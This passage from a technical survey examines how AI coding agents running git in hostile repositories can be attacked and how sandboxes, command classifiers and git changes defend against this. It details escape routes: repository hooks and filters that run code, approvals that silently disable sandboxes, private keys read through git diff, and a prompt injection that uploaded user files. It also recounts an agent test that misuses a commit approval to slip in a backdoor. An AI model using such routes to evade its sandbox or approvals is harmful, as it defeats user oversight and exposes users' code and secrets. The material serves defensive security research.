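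ZTAC's rule therefore covers any file named `HEAD`, at any depth. Git doesn't recognise a directory as a repository unless it contains this file, so the attacker can't avoid the rule by choosing another name for the directory. Claude Code's rule protects `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs` only at the top level of the working directory. On Linux, its sandbox deletes any of these that appear there while a command runs.

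On a disk that ignores case, as macOS disks do by default, `.GIT` and `.git` are the same directory, so a rule about `.git` has to ignore case too. Commey also found that an early version of ZTAC let a script write a file in an unprotected directory and then rename the directory to a protected name. His profiles now stop programs from creating, renaming or removing the directories that the rules name.

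These rules keep an agent from making a clean repository dangerous, but they can't protect against a repository that was already hostile, because the attacker wrote its configuration before the sandbox existed.

### Git calls outside the sandbox

A sandbox around the agent's commands doesn't confine the git calls that the agent makes for its own purposes. The GitSpawn flaw in Codex and the startup call that Li caught are both examples.

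Claude Code has similar gaps by design. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's file tools, hooks, local tool servers and helper commands run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. One of these helpers fills the status line, which many developers use to show the current branch, usually by calling git. On macOS, `git fetch`, `git pull` and `git push` over SSH don't work in the sandbox, so Anthropic tells developers who can't switch to HTTPS to run these commands outside it. In a hostile repository, a `git fetch` run this way could start whatever program is set in `core.sshCommand`.

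Claude Code has also acted on a project's files before the user had said whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code running this early. In the most direct case, the project's settings defined a hook, which Claude Code ran during startup. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code leave such settings unread until the user trusts the folder.

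A vendor can cover all these calls by running the whole agent in a sandbox. Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments recommends this for people who want to confine the built-in tools, tool servers and hooks as well as the commands. ZTAC also confines the agent's own process, and without that sandbox, all ten attacks that bypass the broker succeeded.

The outer boundary can't be as tight as one made for git, because an agent has to contact its model and edit the project. If that is the only boundary, a filter that git starts could use those same permissions. It's therefore better to put a broad boundary around the agent and a strict one around each git call.

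### Secrets that git may read

Many sandboxes restrict reading files much less than writing them. By default, commands run by Claude Code can read almost the whole disk, including files that contain passwords and keys. Anthropic provides settings to block or mask such files, but no default list of them.

`git diff` has an option for comparing any two files, even outside a repository. In one of Commey's attacks, the agent used this option to read a private key under the common sandbox. None of the sandbox's limits applied, because the command wrote nothing and opened no connection. ZTAC's check of git's options doesn't stop this attack, but its sandbox profile blocks the read. When Commey removed ZTAC's sandbox, the attack succeeded.

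The network limit can't prevent this kind of leak, because git returns its output to the agent, which has its own network connections. Limiting those connections to approved servers only partly helps. Both attacks that succeeded against full ZTAC sent an access key to an approved server, one in encoded form and the other in two halves.

Anthropic describes a similar case in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Claude Cowork's network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, which it needs to function. Hidden instructions in a file, together with an attacker's access key, led the agent to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic concluded that approving a server means approving everything anyone can do through it.

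The best reply to this objection is to let git read only a short list of files. A sandbox profile that matches the effect policy keeps the SSH key out of reach. Passwords saved in the repository itself remain readable, and no sandbox around git can stop the agent from passing them on.

Vendors can also keep credentials where the agent can't read them. According to Anthropic, git in the web version of Claude Code connects to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each git operation, for instance that a push goes only to the permitted branch, before adding the user's real credentials. A compromised agent can still misuse a permitted push, but it can't steal the credentials.

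### An approval that switched off the sandbox

Codex's read-only sandbox blocked every lasting change in Li's isolated tests. Li then added rules like those a careful developer might write, approving common inspection tools and forbidding a tool that creates files. When a command matched an approving rule, Codex ran it without the sandbox, even in read-only mode.

By Li's count, 39 of the 55 tool-misuse commands and 15 of the 28 workspace commands would then run unconfined. In live sessions with two models, all ten attacks of this kind succeeded, and Codex never started bubblewrap for them. One approved tool created a file outside the workspace, and another started the tool that the rules prohibited.

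Each part may have seemed reasonable by itself, since confining a command that a developer has vouched for appears unnecessary, and some commands only work outside a sandbox. But the developer had approved the name of an inspection tool, and the sandbox was there for cases where a tool does more than its name suggests. An approval for `git status` has the same weakness, because the developer grants it without a particular repository in mind.

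Li concludes that approval must never loosen confinement. A rule may determine whether a command runs and whether the user sees a prompt, but the sandbox should be the same either way. If a command needs more access, the user should see what that access includes and grant it separately.

Claude Code's documented defaults break this principle by letting the agent retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, without a prompt. This is dangerous for git in a hostile repository, because the repository's own filter can cause the failure. Anthropic acknowledges in its post that a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and that a malicious prompt or a tired user can get that process to skip the sandbox.

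Willison (2026), a software developer who welcomed that post, complains that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how much to trust them. The rule about second attempts supports his complaint, since a user could hardly guess it from the word "sandbox".

Users can turn off the second attempt with the `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting. Before version 2.1.285, however, a project's own settings file could turn it back on, so whoever supplied the repository could allow its programs to run outside the sandbox on the second attempt.

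## The git project's view of untrusted repositories

Classifiers and sandboxes both work from outside git. The third position is that git itself should not start a repository's programs until the user decides to trust the repository. When git is about to run a configured command, it has a record of which file the command came from, whereas an outside tool has to work that out separately. Git's developers have debated this change since at least 2017 but haven't made it.

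### A list of harmless settings

Nieder (2017), in *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, a message to git's mailing list, described a user on a shared computer who sets a harmful program as the pager in a repository's local configuration. The user tells the system administrator that git's output looks odd. The administrator investigates by running `git log`, which starts the program with the administrator's rights. Nieder found it hard to blame the administrator for not reading the configuration first. In another of his cases, similar to the image library, somebody sends a zipped repository to a git expert and asks for help recovering data.

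Nieder proposed a list of settings that git could safely honour from local configuration. Git would ignore the rest. A user who wanted a different pager in one repository would keep that setting in a file in the home directory, and the repository's configuration could include the file. Hooks would work in a similar way. These changes would apply only if the user turned them on, to avoid breaking existing repositories.

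Hamano had questions about the details but thought the plan for hooks sounded workable. King doubted that git could determine on its own which repositories to trust. He wrote that checking file ownership helps only on shared machines and that nothing on the disk shows whether a zip file's contents deserve trust, so someone has to tell git which repositories to trust.

King agreed that listing safe settings is better than listing dangerous ones, but he still expected some innocent-looking setting to give an attacker more access, for instance by pointing a submodule outside the repository. He asked whether a safe mode should ignore all local configuration except the storage format, though he thought this would break some features.

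Under Nieder's plan, the repository picks one of the user's prepared files. King also preferred that authority always come from outside the repository, with the user's own configuration naming the repository's path and the settings for it. Conditional includes already allow this. King's version is safer when an attacker wrote the repository, because the attacker can't choose among the user's programs.

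King's last concern was how people would use a safe mode. Working from a clone was already the safest method, but he said that "nobody actually does that". A safe mode would be an improvement, but it might encourage people to open risky repositories, where they would be exposed to flaws the mode doesn't cover, such as a bug in how git reads the index. He didn't know which effect would be larger.

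Stefan Beller, another contributor, compared git with a web browser, which is supposed to keep the user safe while running code from strangers' sites. The git project promised safety only for cloning and fetching, and he favoured moving towards the browser's standard. Browsers rely heavily on sandboxing that code, but nobody in the thread suggested building a sandbox into git.

### Two expectations of git

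The question returned in 2022, after git's developers had added the ownership check. Stolee (2022), in *What is Git's Security Boundary?*, described two views of what git owes its users:

- Git must withstand attacks from other machines over a network protocol, but it can trust data that is already on the disk. Users should inspect the files they check out before using them.
- Git commands should be as safe as a text editor, especially those that don't use the network. If somebody can plant a malicious repository and persuade another user to run git there, git should protect that user as well as it can.

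Stolee took the first duty for granted and asked how much of the second git should accept. In the case of the image library, the developer should have inspected the archive according to the first view, whereas according to the second, `git status` must not run the monitor script.

Stolee suggested that git start an external program only if the system's or the user's configuration specified it, or if it was on a list of known tools. A repository's local configuration could choose among these programs but not add to them. The plan would eventually remove the hooks directory, which would require a breaking release. He conceded that converting every place where git starts a program might be too big a job for anyone to be confident that git was safe afterwards.

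The first reply came three weeks later from Ævar Arnfjörð Bjarmason, another git developer, who objected that the plan covered too few settings. Local configuration can also turn off certificate checks or weaken the checks on data that git fetches. Other tools, such as git-annex, store their own commands in git's configuration, and git can't distinguish these from other values. A list of known tools is also tricky because some, such as the text editor Emacs, accept options that run code.

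Bjarmason wanted git to copy how Emacs handles settings that come with a file. Emacs applies those classified as harmless, prompts the user about the others and can save the answers. The user would approve particular values instead of a whole directory, and would have to approve any changed value again. Stolee answered that git has many harmless settings and keeps gaining more, so somebody would have to classify each one. Bjarmason replied that git could ignore unclassified settings until the user allowed them.

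Such prompts would work poorly in coding agents. Users already approve most prompts, and they would probably give little thought to one about an unfamiliar configuration value.

### Git and make

*Using Git securely in shared services* (Blau, 2022), a set of notes from the git contributors' summit of September 2022, records a more basic disagreement. Taylor Blau, a git developer, said nobody would ask such questions about `make`, a tool that builds software by running commands from the project's own files. He considered git "inherently make-like". Nieder replied that people who run `make` know it may run arbitrary commands, but they don't expect this when just browsing code. He thought it would be hard to change git's behaviour and harder to change what users expect.

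Existing workflows support Blau's side. Git lets local settings run programs because projects want their own hooks, editors and file monitors. At the summit, another developer, brian m. carlson, said that letting local configuration override the user's is an important feature that git should not lose. Restrictions have also broken things before. According to carlson, the ownership check broke containers, shared repositories and even the detection of whether a directory is a repository.

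The evidence for Nieder's side is informal. In *Secure git against involuntary arb. code execution without feature loss*, Lohmann (2025) wrote that every git user he had spoken to, except one core maintainer, was shocked at how simple such an attack was. Agent designers seem to have shared the users' assumption when they listed `git status` as harmless. If Blau's comparison is right, a command gate should ask for approval before running `git status` in an unknown repository, as it does for `make`.

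### Ignore the settings or refuse to run the programs

King told the summit that the safest option was to ignore local configuration. Another participant replied that reading it does no harm and that git should instead refuse to execute code outside directories the user has marked as safe. Later proposals follow one approach or the other.

carlson (2024), in *Limited operations in unsafe repositories*, asked for a few commands that would work even in another user's repository, including `git rev-parse` and the listing of configuration. Git LFS, for example, has to locate the git directory, and the ownership check can prevent this. In carlson's view, programs that use git shouldn't each have to write their own repository discovery and configuration parsing. The same objection applies to a classifier that imitates git from scratch.

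Earlier, carlson had tried to give `rev-parse` a mode that starts no programs, but found that a function the command calls starts them. This is one more reason to trace the exact `rev-parse` queries that ShellPlan runs.

King worried that a command limited to safe code might eventually call less limited code by accident. Hamano similarly wrote in *Git clone reads safe.directory differently?* (2024) that it was unclear how a past judgement that a command is safe would stay valid. King therefore suggested running all of git's code and adding protection where git loads local configuration or looks for hooks. With an `--assume-unsafe` option, git would skip both unless the user had listed the directory as safe. Patrick Steinhardt, another developer, pointed out that git must still read the settings that describe the storage format. He preferred to sort settings by whether git needs them to access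 the repository, because the list of needed settings is much shorter than a list of safe ones.

In October 2025, Lohmann proposed that git put a secret token in every repository the user creates or clones, and run a repository's programs only if the token is present. The unpacked image library wouldn't have a token. But carlson pointed out that anybody who can read one of the user's repositories could copy its token into a hostile one.

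carlson wanted an option that restricts which programs local configuration may start. The user would list the permitted keys and hooks, and could also choose to "Never honour local config to execute code". The user would put exceptions for particular repositories in conditionally included files. Those conditions would have to be based on the repository's path, because an attacker could set a hostile repository's branch or remote URL to match a condition and so gain permission.

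King answered that git's developers should decide how git behaves in an untrusted repository before they decide how users mark one, so Lohmann had started with the wrong question. He wanted programs that call git, such as shell prompts, to turn the protection on themselves, and he wanted the developers to consider a new default after some experience with it.

Lohmann then sent patches, *Allow enforcing safe.directory* (Lohmann, 2025), which use King's option name, `--assume-unsafe`, for a different behaviour. With this option, git refuses to run unless the user has listed the directory in `safe.directory`, even if the user owns the files. In the image library, the agent would get an error instead of a status report.

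In the last message of the *Allow enforcing safe.directory* thread, on 16 October 2025, Hamano noted that git also treats a repository as safe when the caller names its git directory. ZTAC always names the directory, so the proposed option would not have protected ZTAC. There is no sign that Hamano merged the patches.

| Proposal | `git status` in the image library | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
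| Nieder: honour only listed settings | runs and ignores the monitor and the filter | somebody has to judge every setting |
| King: skip local configuration and hooks | runs and ignores both | some features break, and reports can be wrong |
| Stolee: start only installed programs | runs and starts neither | developers must convert every place where git starts a program |
| Bjarmason: approve individual values | ignores both or asks about them | users have to judge unfamiliar values |
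| carlson: restrict programs from local configuration | runs and starts neither, unless the user permits the key | git must check the source of every command it runs |
| Lohmann: distrust the user's own files | refuses to run | users have to trust the whole repository or do without git |

King's and carlson's proposals are the most useful for an agent, because `git status` still gives an answer and nobody has to approve anything. King's protection is easier to keep complete, since git would ignore new executable settings in local configuration by default, whereas under carlson's proposal a developer could forget to add the check for one. But carlson's gives more accurate output, because git still uses harmless local settings such as `core.fileMode`.

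### The new default for bare repositories

Git's developers have prepared a narrower change for Git 3.0. Schindelin (2026) made `explicit` the default value of `safe.bareRepository`, so git will refuse to use a nested bare repository that it finds by searching. He argued that a user who clones a project containing such a repository may only need to change into its directory to run an attacker's code, because many shell prompts run `git status` in the background. Anyone who relies on the old behaviour can set the value back to `all` in the user's or the machine's configuration.

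Much of the work went into git's own tests, many of which run git inside a bare repository. Schindelin first rewrote individual tests in 17 patches. In late April, at Hamano's suggestion, he replaced those patches with a series of eight that mostly keeps the old value for the existing tests.

In *tests*, the discussion of the first series, Hamano (2026) wrote that he didn't think the new default was a bad thing in the longer term. But he suspected it might be a bit more disruptive than the other breaking changes, which include a new default hash function for new repositories.

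The change appears to be in git's code. Git's *t0035 safe bare repository*, a test file in the source tree in September 2026, checks that git refuses such repositories by default, but only in builds with breaking changes turned on. Git's draft notes for version 2.55 also list related test preparation as merged. Ordinary builds keep the old default because git's developers keep breaking changes behind a compile-time switch until the next major release.

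Git 3.0 has not shipped. *When should we release Git 3.0?* (carlson, 2025) reported a plan to release it in about a year, but GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026) gives a later schedule from the 2026 contributor summit. Version 2.98 should appear in December 2026, and versions 2.99 and 3.0 together in spring 2027. The last two will differ only in whether the breaking changes are on. Version 2.99 will also get long-term support, for platforms without a Rust toolchain, so a maintained version of git will keep the old default after 3.0 appears, and vendors will still have to set `explicit` themselves.

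The new default won't protect the developer with the image library, whose git directory is an ordinary `.git`. No release so far restricts executable local settings in general. In mid-October 2026, Git's home page listed 2.56.0, released on 28 September, as the latest version. Neither GitLab nor Linuxiac's *Git 2.56 Released With Safer Conflict Resolution and Performance Gains* lists such a restriction among 2.56's features. No patch to add one has turned up since September, although it would be easy to miss on a busy mailing list.

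Git's draft notes for 2.55 refer to hook scripts defined through configuration. Stolee argued in 2022 that any new way to configure hooks should be more secure than the hooks directory. If git accepts these definitions from local configuration, redirecting only `core.hooksPath` may not block them. Vendors that rely on this override should retest it.

### What a switch in git would change

If git had a switch like carlson's that stopped it from running any hook in the git directory and any program named by local configuration, `git status` in the image library would refresh the index without the monitor script and hash the images without the filter.

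The switch would remove the hardest part of static classification. The gate would no longer have to predict which local settings start programs, or query a hostile repository to find them. It would also stop escalating commands just because a developer had moved the hooks directory or defined an unused filter. It would still have to check the command's arguments, the environment and the version of git.

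For isolated execution, the switch would disable the filters that pinned settings miss, since it would work whatever name the attacker gave the filter. The caller could also keep the user's configuration, so Git LFS would keep working and large files wouldn't appear as modified. But a filter that a project legitimately defines in local configuration would stop working, and git could then report unchanged files as changed.

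The switch would help most with git calls that neither design covers. If the user could turn it on once in the global configuration, it would also protect editors, shell prompts and the git calls that agents make at startup. The monitor script would stay harmless even if the developer opened the image library in an editor a week later.

Several routes would remain open:

- An attributes file could still send files through a filter from the user's own configuration, and a remote URL could still activate the user's conditional settings.
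- Local settings that name no program could still redirect a push to another server or turn off certificate checks.
- Git's own options could still write a file or read a private key, and git could still fetch missing objects over the network.
- An attacker could still exploit a bug in how git reads the index or other files.
- Tools such as git-annex could still run commands that they find in git's configuration.

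Vendors would also have to handle older versions of git. Git stops with an error when it gets a global option it doesn't recognise, but it silently ignores an unknown environment variable or configuration key. A vendor that set the switch through a variable or key would have to check the version first, because an older git would ignore the switch and run the attacker's programs.

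## When the repository changes between the check and the run

A classifier's verdict is based on the repository's files as they were when the gate read them. Git then reads the configuration again when it starts, and the index, attributes files and working tree as it needs them. If another process changes the configuration between the two reads, git runs with settings the gate did not approve. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* race.

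Isolated execution largely avoids the problem because the kernel checks each access when a program attempts it, and a command-line override replaces a key's value no matter what the config file contains when git reads it.

### A check followed by a run

Suppose the image library instead arrives with a clean configuration, but one of its tests starts a process that keeps running after the tests finish. The agent runs the tests in a sandbox that lets them write anywhere in the project. Git runs outside the sandbox because the gate has approved it.

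| Step | The gate and git | The leftover process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the gate lists the settings and finds only permitted keys | waits |
| 2 | the gate approves `git status` | defines a file monitor in the local configuration |
| 3 | git starts and reads the configuration, including the new setting | |
| 4 | git refreshes the index and starts the monitor | |

The attacker has moved from a confined process to an unconfined one. If the tests had run without a sandbox, the attacker wouldn't have needed git. Even a gap of only a few milliseconds between check and run gives little protection, because a process can keep rewriting the file until one write lands at the right moment.

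Several kinds of process could make the change:

- An earlier command may still be running, such as a test, a build or a local web server.
- The shell runs the stages of a pipeline at the same time, so one stage can write while git reads in another.
- A second agent may be working in the same repository, and a prompt injection may have reached it separately.
- The developer's editor and its extensions can write at any time. They aren't hostile themselves, but some run tasks that the project's own files define.

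*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) found only two papers on such races in agents. In one, combining prompt rewriting, state monitoring and merged tool calls reduced the share of agent runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. This reduction is useful, but a gate meant to be sound needs a different kind of defence.

### Monitors that judged system calls

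Operating-system researchers ran into the same problem more than twenty years ago. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes lessons from building Janus, a sandbox in which an ordinary process decided whether to allow another program's system calls (its requests to the kernel). When the program tried to open a file, a kernel module paused it and passed the request to Janus. If Janus allowed the request, the kernel resumed the call and looked up the file itself.

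Some of Janus's bugs came from duplicating state the kernel already kept. It recorded each network socket's protocol when the program created the socket, but its programmers had overlooked a system call that makes an existing socket number refer to a different socket. A program could therefore get approval for one kind of socket and use another. Several people read the code over several years without noticing this. Janus also tried to work out for itself which file a path led to, and got that wrong. Garfinkel's remedy for both was to query the kernel, much as ShellPlan queries git instead of imitating it.

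Asking the kernel didn't remove the races, because another process could still replace a permitted file with a symbolic link to a forbidden one after Janus had approved the call. Garfinkel works through three attempts to prevent this by forbidding certain operations:

1. The sandbox refuses to create links to protected files. But such links may already exist.
2. It refuses to create or rename any link. But a program can rename the directory that contains one.
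3. It refuses to open a path that ends in a link. But any directory earlier in the path can be a link as well.

Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* later demonstrated attacks that exploit such timing on three other systems of this type: GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG.

*Ostia* (Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, 2004) changes which process performs the operation. The kernel blocks all of the confined program's direct requests to open files. The program must instead send each request to a trusted helper process, which checks the policy, opens the file itself and passes back the open file. Because the helper controls how it opens the file, it can prevent a swapped link from redirecting it. Garfinkel and colleagues note that delegation doesn't prevent every race by itself, since a helper that opened files naively would be vulnerable to the same attacks. The kernel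 part of Ostia needed about 200 lines of code, compared with 1,400 for the second version of Janus.

### How far the comparison reaches

For a command gate, git takes the kernel's place. The gate approves a request, and git then looks up everything again.

Checking git is easier than what Janus had to do in one respect. Janus had to judge a hostile program while it was running, and it did not support multithreaded programs because their threads could change shared state during a check. Git isn't hostile and does nothing until the gate starts it, so an attacker needs some other process to change the repository after the check. If the system can guarantee that no such process exists, the attacker can't make that change before git runs.

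Ostia's remedy, however, doesn't carry over well to git. A helper can open one file and hand it over, but `git status` may read thousands of files, and git opens them itself, by name. ZTAC's broker starts git on the agent's behalf but doesn't access files for it. To do that, the broker would have to reimplement git or intercept git every time it opens a file.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox for agent code in which a supervising process intercepts system calls that need a decision at run time. The supervisor performs some of these calls on the program's behalf, as Ostia's helper did. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which directories a program may write to, through Landlock without involving the supervisor. Fixed rules are enough to enforce most of the effect policy for `git status`, so there is little reason to use a supervisor there.

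### ShellPlan: no other writer beside git

ShellPlan repeats its configuration check just before it launches each git command, so it detects any setting changed earlier in the same command line. It also rejects any pipeline in which a stage running at the same time as git writes to a file through redirection or runs a program ShellPlan has no specification for. Such a program, for example a test runner, can't run alongside git even if a developer's rule permits it.

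As Li describes it, this rule covers only a single command line. A permitted test runner could leave behind a process that changes the configuration during a later `git status`. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because Li excludes programs that run project code from the formal guarantee, but agents routinely run tests. A sandbox that keeps the tests from writing to the git directory, as Codex's seems to do, would stop the attack regardless of timing. ShellPlan neither provides nor requires such a sandbox.

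When a command writes to an ordinary file, ShellPlan checks the target again as it opens it. It confirms that the path still leads to the approved location, then walks down from the top of the workspace one directory at a time, refusing links and comparing each directory's identity with the expected one. It empties the file only after confirming that it is a regular file with no second name. This second check matters because Li's second audit had found that an attacker could replace a parent directory with a link after ShellPlan approved the write. In the third audit, ShellPlan rejected every such attempt when it opened the file.

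Li then tested the second check over 1,000 rounds. In each round, ShellPlan wrote a line to a file in a directory while a separate process repeatedly switched that directory between a real directory and a link to a location outside the workspace.

| Outcome | Rounds |
|---|---|
| ShellPlan wrote inside the workspace | 83 |
| the system returned a path error | 145 |
| ShellPlan escalated the command before running it | 16 |
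| ShellPlan rejected the target on opening it | 15 |
| ShellPlan stopped with an unhandled exception | 741 |
| ShellPlan wrote outside the workspace | 0 |

The exceptions occurred when a directory disappeared during a check. An exception stops the write, which is good for security, but in nearly three-quarters of the rounds ShellPlan stopped on an exception that its code didn't handle. The protection then depends on the calling program, which must treat a crash as a refusal and not fall back on an ordinary shell.

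The test also provides no direct evidence about git. It covered a race over the target of a redirection, which ShellPlan opens itself and can verify after opening. Git opens the repository's configuration files itself, after ShellPlan has checked them, so ShellPlan can't verify what git opened. Li reports no test in which a process changed the configuration between ShellPlan's queries and the start of git.

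### ZTAC: no process left behind

ZTAC's broker handles one request at a time, and the programs it starts can't create further processes, so when git runs, no earlier request has left a program running that could change the repository. Other agents that use the same broker have to wait until the current request finishes.

For the agent's own file requests, the broker adds a walk like ShellPlan's, going from the workspace to the file one directory at a time without following links. On a read, the broker also compares the identity of the file it reaches with that of the file it approved. Commey's early version refused links only in the last part of the path, repeating the third failed attempt that Garfinkel had described.

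Commey tested the two defences with a Python script that tries to leave a process running. That process swaps a workspace directory for a link to the user's home directory while the agent reads through it. The agent had 2.8 seconds to read in each trial.

| Configuration | Successful swaps in 10 trials |
|---|---|
| direct access to tools, no defence | 10 |
| full ZTAC | 0 |
| ZTAC without the walk | 0 |
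| ZTAC without the ban on new processes | 0 |
| ZTAC without either | 10 |

Either defence alone stopped this attack in all ten trials, but that result is statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 26%. The better reason to trust the ban is that it prevents the swapping process from starting. However, it also makes builds that start subprocesses fail. Commey points out that a Linux *cgroup*, a kernel mechanism for managing a set of processes together, could allow subprocesses and still ensure that they all end with the request.

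These trials tested races against a file read, not a git run. The broker identifies programs and working directories only by their paths, so the walk doesn't help when the broker starts git. For git, ZTAC relies on there being no other process. If a write did occur between the check and the run, the pinned settings would still override the file monitor, and the sandbox would block a newly defined filter.

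The gap can grow from milliseconds to minutes when a person has to approve the command. In one of Commey's attacks, an agent stages a typo fix and asks to commit it. After the reviewer approves, the agent stages a file containing a backdoor and then uses the approval. An early version of ZTAC committed both changes. Approvals now expire after ten minutes and are valid only if the latest commit, the current branch, the packed references and the index are unchanged. Commey warns that this doesn't give the same assurance for merges or checkouts, which depend on other branches and on the working tree.

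### Writers outside the system

Neither design can stop writes by a program it didn't start. Li's containment result for writes covers files that stay unchanged and the permitted stages of a single pipeline. Commey assumes that nothing outside ZTAC changes the workspace during a request, but notes that the developer's editor might.

If an outside process adds a filter just after ShellPlan's check, git runs the filter with whatever access git has, whereas ZTAC's sandbox would block it. But ZTAC's search for hard links can also miss one that an outside process creates between the search and the program's start.

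A developer who edits the configuration during a session is unlikely to add an attacker's program. A second agent is a greater danger, especially if it runs without the same protection. Giving each agent its own clone separates their configuration files, whereas linked worktrees share the main one.

A gate could also repeat its check immediately before git starts. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to do this for agents that change shared infrastructure. A *version check* blocks the action if anything has changed, while a *predicate check* re-examines only the facts that determine whether the action is safe. For git, comparing hashes of the configuration files would cause a needless prompt when the developer corrects an email address, whereas rechecking the keys against the permitted list would not. However, the paper's predicate check runs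 at the point of the write, while a gate can only check before git starts and reads the files. Repeating the check therefore shortens the period in which the files can change unnoticed but does not eliminate it.

### When git itself changes

A classifier also relies on an older check, made when its developers decided which git options and configuration keys are harmless. If the user's package manager installs a newer version of git, the classifier goes on applying conclusions drawn from the old one. Garfinkel gave the same warning about tools that duplicate the kernel's work, noting that "real-world kernels do change, after all".

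When git is upgraded after the audit, the gap lasts for months instead of milliseconds. But no attacker chooses when the upgrade happens, so the gate can close the gap by checking git's version before each command and escalating until the vendor has audited that version. Sandlock similarly checks at startup which Landlock features the kernel supports, and refuses to run below a fixed minimum instead of silently applying a weaker policy. A gate for git would also need a maximum version, because newer versions may not have been audited yet.

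An upgrade can also make ZTAC's pinned settings and refused options outdated. The sandbox would still block a program named by a new configuration key, but it would not stop a new option from writing a file inside the git directory, where ZTAC lets git write.

### Checking a private copy

Janus copied a system call's arguments into kernel memory, checked the copy and made the kernel use that same copy, so no other process could change the arguments between the check and the call. This took about a quarter of the kernel module's code, and a mistake in that code could have let the program read kernel memory.

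A gate could do the same for git. It would copy the git directory to a place that no agent process can write to, check the copy's configuration, and use the copy with the developer's files in the same way as the git directory of a fresh clone. It would also have to write the values from any included files directly into the copied configuration, because git would otherwise read those files again. If a process changes the original during the copying, the copy may contain a mix of old and new contents, but git will still use the same copy that the gate checked.

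This closes the gap for configuration and hooks. Files in the working tree can still change during the run and make the report out of date. A changed attributes file could also activate one of the user's own filters.

Maintaining the copy takes considerable work. Like a clone, it goes out of date with each new commit, so the gate has to update it before every command or accept outdated results. Git saves the refreshed index in the copy, so the next `git status` repeats the refresh unless the gate keeps that index. Copying the working tree as well would take far longer, because the copied files would no longer match the index and git would have to hash many or all of them again. Sandlock has a copy-on-write mode that keeps a program's file changes separate from the original files. If the tests ran in that mode, a process they left behind couldn't alter the configuration that git reads, and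 the gate wouldn't need a copy. This wouldn't protect against changes made by programs running outside Sandlock, such as the editor.

A private copy also removes most of the need for a verdict. The caller can copy only the permitted keys and run `git status` without a prompt, rather than decide whether the attacker's settings are acceptable. ShellPlan's list would still be useful for choosing those keys, but as part of isolated execution.

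## What each design guarantees, assumes and costs

A list of permitted keys protects the user only if its author is right about what git does with each key. A sandbox doesn't depend on that knowledge, but its profile has to forbid everything the effect policy forbids, and git has to run inside it. Li and Commey each state what their system should guarantee and what they assume, so readers can compare their claims.

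### Deciding in advance or watching the run

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares ways of making an untrusted program obey a security policy. A *static analysis* must accept or reject the program in finite time, before it runs. An *execution monitor* watches the program run and steps in when it is about to do something forbidden.

One example is the policy that a program never writes to a disk's boot sector. No static analysis can correctly decide whether a program obeys this policy for every possible program, because it would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. A static analysis can still prevent every such write if it also rejects some harmless programs. A monitor avoids this problem by waiting until the program tries to write there. Given the same information, monitors can enforce every policy that static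 analyses can, and some that static analyses can't.

This result doesn't rule out an exact judgement about git, which is a single program that people can study. But a clean filter can be any program, so ShellPlan can't determine in general whether one is harmless, and it escalates git commands in any repository whose local configuration defines one. A sandbox can let the filter start and block only what it must not do, although ZTAC also blocks the filter from starting.

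Hamlen and colleagues don't conclude that monitors are always better. A monitor usually slows the program down, and it may catch a violation only partway through the program's work, so somebody has to undo what was already done. Partial work hardly matters for `git status`, but it could matter for a checkout that the sandbox stops midway.

A monitor also can't enforce a rule about something it can't observe. The kernel can detect that git is opening the repository's configuration file for writing, but not whether git is recording which server a new branch follows or carrying out an attacker's instruction. A gate that parses the command's options can often distinguish the two.

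Hamlen and colleagues describe another method, *program rewriting*, which changes a program before it runs. The changed program must always obey the policy, and a program that already obeyed it must behave as before. Neutralising git's configuration is similar if git and its settings together count as the program. ZTAC's pinned settings then meet neither requirement, because a repository's filter still runs, and without the user's configuration git can report unchanged Git LFS files as modified.

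### The argument for a classifier

A classifier is sound if git runs the command the classifier analysed, uses the settings it checked, and does nothing the policy forbids. The last condition is the hardest to establish because it covers everything git might do with that command and those settings.

An allowlist limits what has to be checked, because the gate refuses any option or configuration key that isn't listed. Whoever writes the list has to show that the listed options and keys are harmless, separately and together, in the versions of git that the gate accepts. A blocklist would require showing that every unlisted option and key is harmless, including those that git's developers haven't written yet.

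Li proves two theorems about ShellPlan. The *single interpretation* theorem concerns ShellPlan's own behaviour. If ShellPlan doesn't approve a command, it may run only its own fixed queries. It starts no part of the command and opens none of the files named in the command's redirections. If ShellPlan does approve, every process it starts directly is either one of those queries or an approved command that passed a second check after ShellPlan expanded its variables and wildcards. ShellPlan passes no part of the command's text to a shell.

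The *effect containment* theorem covers commands that use only tools ShellPlan has specifications for. It guarantees that the only resulting processes are the approved commands, ShellPlan's queries, and helper programs named in trusted configuration. Apart from what those helpers write, the only files that change are permitted redirection targets, temporary files created by `sort`, and the index that `git status` or `git diff` refreshes. For the two git commands, this is close to what the effect policy allows.

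Li needs two assumptions for effect containment:

- The inherited environment, the user's and the machine's configuration, and the programs outside the workspace are trustworthy.
- Each specified tool behaves as its specification describes. Git, for example, writes only the index when it gets permitted options and a vetted configuration, and starts other programs only because trusted configuration tells it to.

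Li's proof shows that ShellPlan calls git only in vetted ways. It assumes that git is harmless when called in those ways, which is much of what a user would want the theorem to prove. The evidence for that assumption comes from Li's audits of options and configuration keys. If an attacker crafts an index file that exploits a bug in git, the assumption is false and the theorem no longer applies, even if every option and key was vetted.

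The theorem also leaves out two parts of the effect policy. It doesn't cover network connections, because Li counts only program starts and lasting file changes as effects, and the threat model excludes reading files outside the workspace. The paper only sketches the proofs, so outsiders can't check them in full until Li releases the complete versions, which is planned for after publication and a 90-day disclosure period.

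### Zero of 4,174

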